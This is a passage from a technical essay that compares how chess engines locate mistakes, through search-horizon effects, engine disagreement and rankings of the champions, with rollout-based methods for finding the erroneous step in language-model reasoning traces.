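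In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves of human players at different levels. They also trained a separate network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated that chance from a table of how often Lichess players actually won from each evaluation, rather than from a formula. If the table and the formula both gave a loss of 12 percentage points, the move would be a blunder for Maia's developers, a mistake on Lichess and an inaccuracy for Hebbar and colleagues.

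How a study defines a blunder affects what it can find. In a test where half the moves were blunders, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's network predicted 67.7% correctly from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had the players' ratings, the time left and the engine evaluation. As in the endgame study, most of the predictive power came from the position. But part of that power may have come from the definition of a blunder. A player whose chance of winning is below 10% can't lose 10 points, so a network can rule out a blunder just by recognizing a hopeless position. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out every position in which no blunder was possible.

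Leaving out the moves closest to a cutoff can reduce its influence. Hebbar and colleagues excluded the 60 of their 325 positions in which the move lost between 10 and 20 points. Human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, and the researchers argue that scoring a model on them would measure "agreement with a cutoff" instead of the ability to tell good moves from bad. The reasoning is sound, but because of the difference in scale, they excluded moves that Lichess would call mistakes or blunders. Moves that lost between 5 and 10 points, which Lichess would call inaccuracies, stayed in the test as good moves.

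Lichess also grades moves without any cutoff, by giving each one an accuracy score that falls smoothly as the loss of Win% grows:

$$\text{Accuracy\%} = 103.1668\,e^{-0.04354\,d} - 3.1669,$$

where $d$ is the loss in points. The move from +600 to +500 scores 84%, the one from 0 to −100 scores 66%, and the one from 0 to −300 scores 31%. On this scale the moves from +600 to +300 and from +600 to +299 both score about 50%, as they should. A player who wants to know which move lost the game still has to decide how low a score is low enough.

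## Search depth and drops that appear too late

Analysis software can mark the wrong move whatever cutoff it uses, because the engine searches only a limited number of half-moves ahead. A losing move looks harmless if its punishment lies beyond that limit. The evaluation falls later, when the punishment comes within the engine's range, and the software marks whatever move the player has just made. Hans Berliner, a computer chess researcher, named this kind of misjudgment the horizon effect in 1973.

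### Where the search stops

An engine scores the positions at the end of its search largely by counting pieces, and the count can be misleading if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If the last half-move is a queen taking a defended knight, the count includes the gain of the knight but not the coming loss of the queen. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes the usual remedy in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The engine continues past its nominal depth along captures, checks and escapes from check, and counts the pieces only when it reaches a quiet position. Some engines also search further when the evaluation depends heavily on a single move.

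These extensions move the horizon without removing it. A player about to lose a queen in six half-moves might give up a rook to delay the loss to the eighth. A search of six half-moves then no longer reaches the loss of the queen, so the engine rates the sacrifice higher, although the player will lose both pieces. The evaluation falls only some moves after this mistake, when the loss of the queen is again within the search depth.

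Engines search in rounds, first to depth 1, then to depth 2 and so on, and produce a new evaluation each time. These evaluations show how deep an engine had to search before it rated a particular bad move as a mistake.

### Kramnik's knight capture

In the fifth game of the 2008 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik, playing White against Viswanathan Anand, took a pawn with a knight on move 29 and lost because of it. Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post about research with Tamal Biswas, discusses the position.

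Kramnik, playing White, chose 29.Nxd4. Black's queen can take the knight, but a white rook then attacks the queen and the black knight behind it. The game continued 29...Qxd4 30.Rd1 Nf6 31.Rxd4 Nxg4 32.Rd7+ Kf6 33.Rxb7 Rc1+ 34.Bf1, which leaves White a pawn ahead. Anand replied 34...Ne3 and Kramnik resigned. If White takes this knight, a black pawn recaptures and White cannot stop it from reaching the last row and becoming a queen.

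Stockfish 6 rated 29.Nxd4 as good for White at depths 9 to 14 and as an error at depth 15. Black's decisive move, 34...Ne3, comes 11 half-moves after 29.Nxd4. It is neither a capture nor a check, so an engine that extends its search only along captures and checks would stop before reaching it.

Biswas's *Designing Intelligent Agents to Judge Intrinsic Quality of Human Decisions* gives the evaluations of an older version, Stockfish 3, at every depth up to 19. The older program needed two more half-moves of depth, which shows that equal depths in different programs are not equivalent. The table compares Kramnik's move with the quiet retreat 29.Nd2, which had the best evaluation at depth 19. The numbers are centipawns from White's side.

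| Search depth | 29.Nxd4 (played) | 29.Nd2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −128 | +144 |
| 6 | +243 | +103 |
| 10 | +91 | +67 |
| 12 | +98 | +6 |
| 16 | +61 | −37 |
| 17 | −259 | −18 |
| 19 | −250 | 0 |

At depth 5, Stockfish 3 already rated the capture as bad, but for the wrong reason. White seemed to lose a knight for a pawn, because the search had not gone far enough to show White winning the piece back. At depth 6 the capture looked excellent, and its evaluation stayed positive for another ten rounds. Deeper search therefore made the evaluation less accurate before improving it.

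### Where a shallower engine would put the mistake

The table also suggests what software with a fixed, smaller depth would have reported about the game. Suppose the engine searches 12 half-moves from each position. After four half-moves of the line, its search reaches as far as a 16-half-move search from the position before 29.Nxd4, and White still looks better. After the fifth it reaches as far as a 17-half-move search, and White looks lost. The fifth half-move is 31.Rxd4, so that is where the evaluation falls. The same reasoning gives the location for other depths:

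| Fixed search depth | Where the evaluation falls | What the move does |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29.Nxd4 | White takes the pawn (the actual mistake) |
| 15 | 29...Qxd4 | Black takes the knight |
| 14 | 30.Rd1 | White attacks the queen |
| 12 | 31.Rxd4 | White takes the queen |
| 10 | 32.Rd7+ | White gives check and attacks a bishop |
| 8 | 33.Rxb7 | White takes the bishop |

These locations are inferred from Biswas's table, not from running an engine on each position. They assume that White could not avoid the refutation after the capture, and that each half-move played brings the refutation exactly one half-move closer. Because engines search some lines deeper than others, the drop could come a little earlier or later.

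At a search depth of 12, the evaluation would drop from about +61 to −259 centipawns when White takes a queen with 31.Rxd4. That is a loss of about 28 points of Win%, easily enough for Lichess to mark the move as a blunder. A player who trusted the mark would look for a better move and probably not find one.

More generally, if a mistake first shows at depth $d$ and the software searches to depth $D$, the evaluation drops $d - D - 1$ half-moves late. When that number is odd, the drop comes on the opponent's move. In the row for depth 15, the evaluation turns in Black's favour just as Black takes the knight, so software that looks for moves that worsen the position of the player who made them would find no mistake by either side.

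If evaluations were exact, a player's move could never improve that player's evaluation. When an engine's evaluation jumps in favour of the player who has just moved, the engine has found something it missed one half-move earlier. The opponent's mistake, if there was one, may lie further back.

The search horizon can also make the evaluation drop after a good move. In the deciding game of the 2010 title match against Veselin Topalov, Anand saw on move 40 that he would win an ending ten moves later, with a king and three pawns on each side. According to *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (2010), many programs evaluated the move as a blunder that allowed a draw, even after searching for minutes. A player who followed the software would have replaced a winning move with a worse one.

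### Stronger players' mistakes take longer to expose

Players tend to go wrong in the positions where evaluations change most with depth, so late drops are common enough for a fixed depth to do harm. Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, measured how a move's evaluation changes with depth using a quantity they call swing. At each depth they took the gap between the move's evaluation and that of the move then rated best, and they gave the gap less weight when one side was far ahead. They then subtracted the gap at the final depth, 19, from the gap at each depth and added up the differences. A move that looks poor at first and turns out to be best has a high positive swing.

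In tournament games from 2006 to 2009, players rated around 2700 found the engine's preferred move 72% of the time when that move's swing was below 1, but only 29% in the group with the highest swing. For players rated around 2200, the figures were 62% and 21%. A shallow search would also have underrated the high-swing moves, so it would have missed many of the moves that the players missed.

Their next measure, the depth of satisficing, applies to the mistakes themselves. The economist Herbert Simon coined "satisficing" for settling on a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. For a mistake that looks like the best move at a low depth, the depth of satisficing is one less than the depth at which the engine exposes the mistake. Kramnik's capture has a depth of satisficing of 14 by Stockfish 6. According to Biswas, the capture kept looking good over many depths, so Kramnik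 was satisfied and stopped calculating.

Many mistakes never rank first at any depth, so the researchers also used averages. They took the mistakes of players with similar ratings and kept those that looked worse as the search went deeper. At each depth, they calculated the average gap to the best-rated move for both the moves the players chose and the moves the engine finally preferred. At low depths the chosen moves have the smaller average gap, and at full depth the preferred moves have none. The depth at which the two averages cross is the group's depth of satisficing. For example, if the chosen moves trail by 20 centipawns at depth 5 and the preferred moves by 30, and the averages meet at depth 8, the group's depth of satisficing is 8.

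Biswas and Regan used the engines Stockfish 6 and Komodo 9 to analyse over 1.08 million moves from more than 17,500 games. These were all the published games from 2010 to 2014 in which both players had ratings close to the same multiple of 50. *Depth of Satisficing* reports that the crossing point rose steadily with rating under both engines, from near zero for novices to slightly above 10 for the best players. It was lower on moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than on moves 9 to 25. The conference paper on this work, *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data* (2016), reports that these differences in skill appear when only the moves on which players erred are analysed.

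A fixed-depth engine will therefore locate strong players' mistakes less accurately than weak players' mistakes. At a search depth of 8, it would detect most of a novice's mistakes immediately, but it would detect more of a grandmaster's late or not at all. Comparing the two players by the moves the engine marks would be unfair to the novice, and the grandmaster would more often study the wrong position when reviewing a game.

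The size of the problem depends on the engine. Depth 10 takes a computer milliseconds, and current analysis usually goes to 20 or more. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), course notes on Regan's model of chess mistakes, states that engines refute most mistakes at low depth. Kramnik's capture is unusual even in elite play.

But the averages may understate the depth of the best players' mistakes, because the analysis counts a mistake as a good move if the engine doesn't expose it by its final depth. In their earlier study, Biswas and Regan estimated that the engine at depth 19 played at a rating of about 2650 when it had to evaluate every move, so it was no stronger than the best players whose moves it evaluated. The engines in the later study were newer, but the same limit applies to them at some greater depth. If strong players make more of these hidden mistakes,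 the depth of mistakes rises more steeply with rating than the measurements show.

### Comparing with the best alternative

Much of the misplaced blame comes from how the software calculates the loss. Lichess compares the evaluation before a move with the evaluation after it. Researchers often compare the played move with the best alternative instead, from the same position and at the same depth. The two methods would agree if evaluations were exact, because a position is worth as much as its best move, but they can differ with an engine because a search that starts after the move reaches one half-move further than a search that starts before it. The before-and-after difference therefore combines the effect of the move with any change in evaluation caused by searching further.

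Kramnik's 31.Rxd4 does not count as a mistake when compared with the alternatives. A 12-half-move search from the position before that move still favours taking the queen, so the loss is zero. The evaluation drops only in the next search, when the drop affects every move White can choose. As long as White keeps playing the best move available, the comparison adds no further loss, however far the evaluation has fallen.

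Comparing moves at equal depth also finds no error in 29.Nxd4, which was the mistake. At depth 12, Stockfish 3 rated it at +98 and Nd2 at +6, so the played move looked better. The method avoids blaming moves that weren't mistakes, but it doesn't extend the search. At depth 16 it does worse than the before-and-after method. Stockfish 3 still rated the capture higher, so the equal-depth loss is zero, while the search of the next position would probably have reached the refutation and shown a fall of about 320 centipawns at the right move. From depth 17, comparing the moves directly also gives the correct answer, with a loss of 241 centipawns.

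A large fall in evaluation with no loss charged to any move at least shows that the engine missed something. In the depth-12 analysis, White's evaluation falls from about +98 to about −250 without a recorded mistake. It then makes sense to search the earlier positions more deeply until one of them has a clearly better alternative. A before-and-after analysis would not reveal the problem, because its changes always add up to the total fall, even when they are assigned to the wrong moves.

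Comparing a move with its alternatives takes more computation. As Regan's *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016) explains, engines normally calculate an exact value only for the move they prefer and show only that the others are worse. To get the value of the played move, an analyst must either have the engine evaluate every move or take the value from the next position. The University at Buffalo notes give a minimum of 5 million positions per search for a quick screening with Stockfish and 200 million for a full analysis of all moves. The faster method may be enough for overall statistics. In *A Chess Firewall at Zero?*, Regan counted moves that lost 150 centipawns or more in about 1.15 million positions, and the two methods gave similar results. Similar totals don't show that both methods mark the same moves, which a player reviewing one game needs to know.

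### Alternatives to a reasoning step

The counterpart for a language model is to return to the prefix before a suspicious step, sample several alternative steps, and estimate the value after each in the same way as for the original. If the value after the original step is no lower than after the alternatives, an earlier step probably caused the drop.

This should help most with a trained model that scores prefixes without completing them, because such a model's score can stay high after an error and fall only at a later step. In the earlier example of counting the numbers divisible by 4 or 6, step 2 falsely claims that the overlap consists of multiples of 24. Suppose a scoring model rates the trace at 0.80 through step 4 and at 0.10 after step 5, which gives the wrong answer of 37. The before-and-after method identifies step 5 as the mistake because the score falls by 0.70 there. But if eight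 alternative versions of step 5 all build on the same false overlap and all score about 0.10, step 5 did not itself make the trace worse. As with Kramnik's capture at depth 12, this rules out the later step without finding the earlier one. The model's score stayed high after the false claim in step 2, so an alternative with the correct claim might not score any higher.

Unlike chess engine evaluations, success rates from rollouts have no search horizon, because every rollout runs to a final answer. When a success rate falls late, recovery may really have become less likely at that point. In the earlier example of a sign error followed by three chances to notice it, the success rate falls most when the model misses the last chance. Half of the alternative steps from that prefix would catch the error and lead to a correct answer, so comparing the model's step with the alternatives would still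 identify the missed check as the mistake. The chess method corrects for evaluations that fall too late, but here the estimate is accurate and the model could still have corrected the error at the last check.

The result also depends on which alternative the step is compared with. If the completer is the model that wrote the trace, comparing with the average alternative gives the ordinary value drop again. Comparing with the best alternative, as in chess, adds information. However, an engine can examine every legal move, while a small sample of a model's possible next steps may contain only versions of the same habitual error.

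Picking the best of several noisy estimates creates a further bias. Suppose eight alternatives all have a true value of 0.50 and each gets eight rollouts. The highest of the eight success rates will be about 0.75 on average, so an equally good original step will seem to have lost 0.25. Running fresh rollouts from the highest-scoring alternative removes this bias, but the method already needs many rollouts. For a trace of 20 steps, the alternatives alone take 1,280, compared with 168 for the ordinary value curve at eight rollouts per prefix.

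## Disagreement between engines, and between engines and game results

Searching deeper doesn't always settle which move was the mistake, because two engines that search equally deep can still disagree. They score the positions at the ends of their lines by different rules. Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, give an example from a game between Emanuel Lasker and José Raúl Capablanca in St Petersburg in 1914. They evaluated the position after White's 12th move with ten versions of six programs, all at a depth of 12 half-moves. Four of the programs took part in two versions, with these evaluations in pawns:

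| Program | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Deep Shredder | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| Fritz | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Rybka | −0.01 | −0.26 |

The other two, Chessmaster and Zappa, gave +0.15 and +0.13. The programs disagreed even about which side was better, and a new version could differ from the old one by 0.35 pawns. By the Lichess formula, the range from −0.35 to +0.20 covers 5.1 points of Win%, just over the cutoff for an inaccuracy.

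Two engines can disagree about the value of a position and still find the same mistakes, because mistakes depend on the differences in value between moves. If one engine rated every position 0.3 pawns lower than another, both would calculate the same loss for each move. Guid and Bratko spent several years testing how far engines agree about the differences between moves.

### Ranking the world champions

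Guid and Bratko's first study, *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006), compared the fourteen world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik by the moves they played in title matches. From the 12th move of each game on, the engine Crafty evaluated the champion's move and the move it rated best, searching 12 half-moves deep, or 13 in endgames. The champion's score was the average difference between the two evaluations, and a difference of more than one pawn counted as a blunder. The study left out moves if both evaluations were more than two pawns from equality, because a player who is winning easily may sensibly choose a safe move over the best one. This left more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 games.

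Players who prefer quiet positions have fewer chances to go wrong, so Guid and Bratko also measured difficulty. Whenever a deeper search changed Crafty's preferred move, they added the gap between the best and second-best moves to the position's total. They then estimated what each champion's average loss would have been if all fourteen had faced the same mix of easy and difficult positions. The table shows seven of them:

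| Champion | Average loss (pawns) | Blunders | Average loss at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 1.1% | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 1.6% | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 1.5% | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 1.9% | 0.130 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 2.6% | 0.137 |
| Euwe | 0.178 | 4.1% | 0.175 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 5.4% | 0.222 |

Capablanca had the lowest average loss of the fourteen players, but he also had the easiest positions. Kramnik ranks above him when difficulty is equalized. Steinitz ranks last by a wide margin with or without that adjustment.

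Many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than the players it was judging. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) responded by repeating the analysis at each depth from 2 to 12. Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz kept their places in the ranking at every depth. The researchers also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

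For the third study, published in 2011, Guid and Bratko used the stronger programs Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. They compared Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz with a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions' games. All three programs ranked Capablanca first, the control group second, Euwe third and Steinitz last at every search depth, even at two half-moves, where a club player would easily outplay them.

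The programs disagreed on the order of closely ranked players. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov at all eleven depths, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov. Fischer did much better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty. Crafty's agreement across depths is weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be, because a preference built into its scoring rules would persist at every depth.

The average losses also changed with depth and differed between programs. Shredder's were similar to Crafty's, but those of the two Rybkas were considerably different. A fixed cutoff, such as counting a one-pawn loss as a blunder, may therefore mark more moves with one program than with another, even if both rank the players in the same order.

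### Whose error is it?

The computer scientist Søren Riis argued in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006) that the whole method was unsound because it measures how much a player resembles Crafty. Crafty would get a perfect score, and much stronger programs would score worse the less they played like it.

The original study contains some evidence against the second prediction. Guid and Bratko used Crafty to evaluate five strong programs' moves in games against leading grandmasters. The programs' average losses ranged from 0.062 to 0.090 pawns, lower than any champion's. However, the study used only four to eight games for each program, and programs may resemble one another in ways unrelated to strength.

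Riis's examples of single moves are harder to answer. Bobby Fischer's rook sacrifice against Bent Larsen was the only way to a clear win, but Crafty at depth 12 rated it 0.41 pawns below its own choice. In 2001 Garry Kasparov played a crushing bishop move against Nigel Short. Crafty rated it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not include it among its 20 best moves. The study's definition would normally count this as a blunder. Guid and Bratko had written that inaccurate evaluations rarely prevent a computer from distinguishing blunders from reasonable moves. Kasparov's move is a counterexample, but Fischer's is not, because a loss of 0.41 pawns is too small to count as a blunder. One counterexample doesn't refute their claim, but a correct ranking of the champions is not evidence that such errors are rare.

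In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta point out that when a player finds the best move and the engine does not, the engine's error counts against the player. Average loss therefore measures distance from the engine's judgment, which is the same as error only if the engine is right. They add that a player who steers the game into difficult positions to trouble the opponent will probably score worse than one who avoids such positions. They also note that the champions' ranking changed with search depth, although the top and bottom places seemed secure.

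Guid and Bratko's reply to their critics uses a simple calculation. Three players choose the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The computer that judges them finds it only 70% of the time. Each position has ten inferior moves, all equally likely when someone errs, and the computer's errors are independent of the players'. The computer credits a player with the best move if both find it or if both make the same error. If $p$ is the player's true rate, $p_c$ the computer's and $n$ the number of inferior moves, the credited rate is

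$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}.$$

The ranking of the players stays the same as long as the computer chooses the best move more often than any particular inferior one, which here means more than one time in eleven. The computer doesn't have to be as good as the players, and the ranking isn't biased towards the player whose strength is closest to the computer's.

The same assumptions also show how reliable the individual marks would be. The first two columns of figures below are Guid and Bratko's, and the other two follow from them:

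| Player | Best moves, in truth | Best moves, by the computer | Moves marked as errors | Share of those marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 63.3% | 36.7% | 74% |
| 2 | 80% | 56.6% | 43.4% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 42% |

The ranking is correct, but nearly three quarters of the strongest player's moves that the computer marks as mistakes were the best moves available. Analysing more games would make the ranking more certain but would not change this share. The marks are least reliable for the strongest player because that player makes few real errors.

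An engine can therefore rank players reliably without reliably locating their mistakes. In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) argue that evaluations only need to be accurate on average, because small errors cancel out over many positions. Suppose an engine typically misjudges the loss from a move by 0.30 pawns, and its errors are independent from one move to the next. Over 2,500 moves, the typical error of the average is only 0.006 pawns. That is much smaller than the 0.13 gap in average loss between Capablanca and Steinitz, though larger than the 0.002 gap between Karpov and Kasparov. For any single move, the typical error is still 0.30 pawns, which is more than the average loss of any champion.

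Averaging doesn't remove errors that depend on the player. In a hypothetical case, the computer finds the best move in 60% of a tactical player's positions and in 75% of a quiet player's. If the tactical player actually chooses the best move 90% of the time and the quiet player 80%, their measured rates are 54.4% and 60.5%, which reverses their order. This example illustrates Riis's objection about style. The adjustment for difficulty may reduce the problem, but it relies on Crafty's own search to identify difficult positions.

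A later ranking suggests that the choice of method matters as well. Friedel (2017) reports in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* that the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot used Stockfish to analyse over two million positions from 26,000 games by world champions. From these he estimated how often each player made mistakes and how large the mistakes were, and predicted the results of matches between the players. Alliot says his predictions were very close to the actual results and better than those from Elo ratings, the standard chess ratings based on game results. Magnus Carlsen came first, and Capablanca doesn't appear among the ten champions in Friedel's table. Alliot changed the games and the statistical model as well as the engine, so the engine may not explain the difference in rankings.

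### Rating players from their moves

Average loss takes no account of the other moves available. A player who makes the only legal move gets a perfect score for it, just like one who finds a brilliant sacrifice. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 moves in each position at depth 13, and modelled how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each one. If $p_0$ is the probability of choosing the engine's preferred move, the probability of choosing move $i$ is

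$$p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the loss from the move in pawns, scaled down when one side is far ahead. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, which determines $p_0$. The number $s$ is lower for players who notice small differences between moves, and $c$ is higher for players who avoid large errors.

Regan and Haworth fitted these two numbers to games between players with nearly equal ratings. For games from 2006 to 2009, the final value of $s$ rose from 0.080 for players rated 2700 to 0.168 for those rated 1600, with one small reversal. The stronger group agreed with Rybka's first choice on 56% of moves and the weaker group on 43%. The relation was regular enough to estimate a rating from the moves in a set of games.

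A single move contributes very little to such a rating. In a level position with only two legal moves, one of which loses a pawn, the fitted model predicts that a player rated 2700 will choose the better move 90% of the time and a player rated 1600 will choose it 79% of the time. These probabilities are so close that seeing the better move played barely helps to tell the two players apart.

Ratings estimated from moves are precise only when there are many moves. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, calculated a rating of 2742 from 51,962 moves in the strongest modern tournaments, with a 95% interval from 2721 to 2762. The players' official ratings averaged 2760. For single tournaments in this group, the rating from the moves ranged from 154 points below the official average to 115 above it. For Paul Morphy's games against Augustus Mongredien in 1859, which had only 129 moves,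 the interval ran from 1782 to 2827, roughly from a strong amateur to a world champion.

These intervals describe uncertainty about the player and shrink as the number of moves grows, but more moves don't make the engine's judgement of any particular move more certain. Regan and Haworth recognised that their method misjudges moves whose strength or weakness appears only at greater depth, and suggested that these errors might cancel out in large enough sets of games. Such cancellation doesn't help determine whether a single move, such as Kramnik's knight capture, was a mistake.

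### Positions that are equal for engines but not for people

Even when engines agree, their evaluations may not predict how people's games end. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, collected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates within 10 centipawns of zero at depth 28. These positions occurred 16.1 million times in the October 2025 Lichess games Park analysed, most of which were fast.

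For each position, Park calculated a skew, which is White's average score minus the score expected from the players' ratings and the time control. If White scores 54% where 51% would be expected, the skew is 3 percentage points. The skew favoured White in some positions and Black in others, and its median size was about 2 percentage points.

To test whether the skews were more than chance, Park divided the players' accounts at random into two groups and kept only games between members of the same group. The skews in one group predicted those in the other with a slope of 0.69, after removing the average for each family of openings. A position whose skew is 5 points above its family's average in the first group will therefore be about 3.5 points above average in the second, on average across positions. A slope of zero would have meant that the first group's skews did not help to predict the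 second's.

Chance error probably explains why the slope is below 1. A position of middling popularity has roughly 1,000 games in each group, so its skew has a standard error of about 1.6 points. This is nearly as large as the median skew, so the true skews are probably somewhat smaller than the measured ones. For the 150 most popular positions, where chance matters less, the slope rises to 0.94. Skews from October also predicted the skews in games from June 2026, with a slope of 0.90.

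In 71 positions, the skew was at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups, equivalent to a rating advantage of about 50 points. Some were sharp positions with well-known traps, but others were quiet, with no immediate tactics.

Park's results show that a position's value when Lichess players complete the game can differ from its value when engines do, without either being wrong. Suppose White moves from a position with a skew of +5 points to one with a skew of −5, and Stockfish evaluates both at zero. White's expected score against people has fallen by 10 points, but the Lichess formula would show no loss. Labels on reasoning steps can likewise change with the completer. Most of Park's skews are much smaller, however, and a typical skew of two points is well below the cutoff for an inaccuracy.

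Park also checked the positions with a second engine, Leela Chess Zero, which rated 1,660 of the 1,661 as roughly equal, so the larger skews are unlikely to come from a peculiarity of Stockfish. But the check was coarse, because Leela examined only 800 positions in each search and Park accepted any evaluation within 0.15 of zero. On Leela's scale of −1 to +1, this allows an expected score up to 7.5 points from even, which is more than most of the skews. Even a finer check would only test whether the positions are equal for engines, so it could not show that people should score equally.

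Slight advantages within Stockfish's 10-centipawn range account for about 2% of the variation in skew within opening families, and a difference of 8 centipawns corresponds to only 0.4 points of White's score.

The study can't show that the positions cause the skews, because players choose which openings to play. White may score badly from a position because it is hard for White to play, or because the people who reach it with Black have memorised the right replies. These players would appear in both groups of accounts and again in June, so the skew would be equally stable under either explanation. Comparing positions only within the same family of openings removes broad differences between openings, but players also specialise in particular lines within a family.

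Thinking times fit both explanations. In the 71 positions with large skews, players on the disadvantaged side took an average of 4.2 seconds for their next move, and those on the favoured side took 2.5. In comparable positions with little skew, players took 3.2 seconds. The disadvantaged side may be slower because its position is harder. But the favoured side is also faster than normal, as expected if those players know the next move by heart. Park plans to separate the two explanations with an experiment that assigns players to positions at random.

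This experiment is easy with language models because researchers can run the same model from every prefix, so no prefix gets a better-prepared completer. Differences as small as Park's would still take many rollouts to detect. When the success rate is near 0.5, measuring the difference between two prefixes with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 rollouts from each.

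## Rollout experiments that measure drops directly

Rollouts take so much compute that early methods for finding errors were designed to use as few prefixes as possible. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* describes OmegaPRM, which repeatedly halves a failed trace. It runs eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. For a trace of 16 pieces, this takes four checks, or 32 rollouts, while checking after every piece would take 128.

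The search depends on a correct prefix always producing at least one success and an incorrect one never producing any. The same paper acknowledges that the resulting labels are noisy. Suppose only the last of the 16 pieces contains an error, and every earlier prefix has a value of 0.3. All eight rollouts from such a prefix fail about 6% of the time, so at least one of the search's four checks gives the wrong result 21% of the time. Checking every prefix in order and stopping at the first without a success would stop too early 59% of the time, because any of the 15 correct prefixes could fail by chance. Halving needs fewer rollouts and is more reliable in this case, but it is just as likely to miss an error that the completer can correct. *MM-PRM* (2025), a later paper on mathematics problems with images, still describes OmegaPRM as finding the first error.

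Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) uses a similar search to find single tokens that raise or lower the success rate. The search splits a trace into segments and compares the success rates at the two ends of each. It discards segments where the change is below a cutoff and keeps splitting the others until it reaches single tokens, which the Phi-4 team calls pivotal tokens. In one solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate began at 0.31 and rose sharply when the model wrote "negative". A few tokens later, an opening bracket followed by "a" lowered it again. The team used a cutoff of 0.2 and 529 rollouts per token here. The standard error of a drop was at most about 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

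The Phi-4 search can miss a fall that is followed by a recovery. If the success rate goes from 0.70 to 0.30 and back up to 0.65 within one segment, the two ends differ by only 0.05, so the search discards the segment.

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran 64 rollouts after every token. They define the critical token as the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% for the rest of the trace. This is close to the unrecoverable step, but it is a single token. They found a critical token in 199 of 200 wrong traces by a Llama model. When they made the model write a different token at that point, about 30% of single attempts succeeded.

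A critical token may cause only a small drop. If the success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.05 early in a trace and reaches zero only much later, the later token is the critical one.

Bachmann and colleagues estimated the success rate at 20 points along each trace, using 128 rollouts per point, and called a total fall of at least 0.3 a "tangent". On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, between 5% and 41% of correct traces contained a tangent, depending on the model. Chance would almost never produce a fall that large with so many rollouts. Their count of steadily rising traces is less reliable because it excludes any trace that falls by more than 0.1 between neighbouring points. Chance alone would exclude about two-thirds of traces whose true success rate stayed at 0.5 throughout. The true share of steadily rising traces is therefore probably higher than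 the 15% to 45% they reported.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the most likely answer at each point in a trace. It calls a trace a "detour success" when the correct answer loses its lead only temporarily, and a "fragile success" when the trace ends correctly although the correct answer was not in the lead at the end.

### Sharp falls at single tokens

Ko and colleagues tested three Qwen models, three Llama models and one Gemma model, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, 100 from MATH-500 and 30 from the 2025 AIME. The researchers then ran 64 rollouts after every token. They call a token a cliff token if the success rate falls there by more than 0.1 plus an allowance for noise. The total threshold is between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on the success rates before and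 after the token.

The rollouts took 4,047 hours on A100 processors, or about 2.5 hours per trace. An AIME trace took about 7.5 hours. Computing time grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more prefixes and each rollout is longer. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, 64 rollouts per token generate about 32 million tokens. Bachmann and colleagues' curves, with 128 rollouts at each of 20 points, would need about 1.3 million tokens for a trace of that length.

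Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the 1,610 traces. Nearly half of those 358 traces had more than one.

### Restarting before and after a cliff

To test whether cliff tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues restarted each of these traces from just before its first cliff token and from just after it. For wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to GSM1K problems, 60% of attempts restarted before the token succeeded, compared with 23% of those restarted after it. Across all 358 traces, including the correct ones, the averages were 56% and 37%.

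The gap between the two restarts is the value drop measured a second time, with fresh rollouts. It shows how much of the original fall was real. The table combines the three problem sets, weighting each model's result by its number of traces:

| Models | Average drop, wrong traces | Average drop, correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (three models) | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Qwen (three models) | 0.16 | 0.05 |
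| Gemma (one model) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Each of these drops was at least 0.18 when first measured. In the correct Qwen traces, most of the drop disappeared in the second measurement. In four wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B to GSM1K problems, restarts from before the token succeeded 38% of the time, and restarts from after it succeeded 36% of the time.

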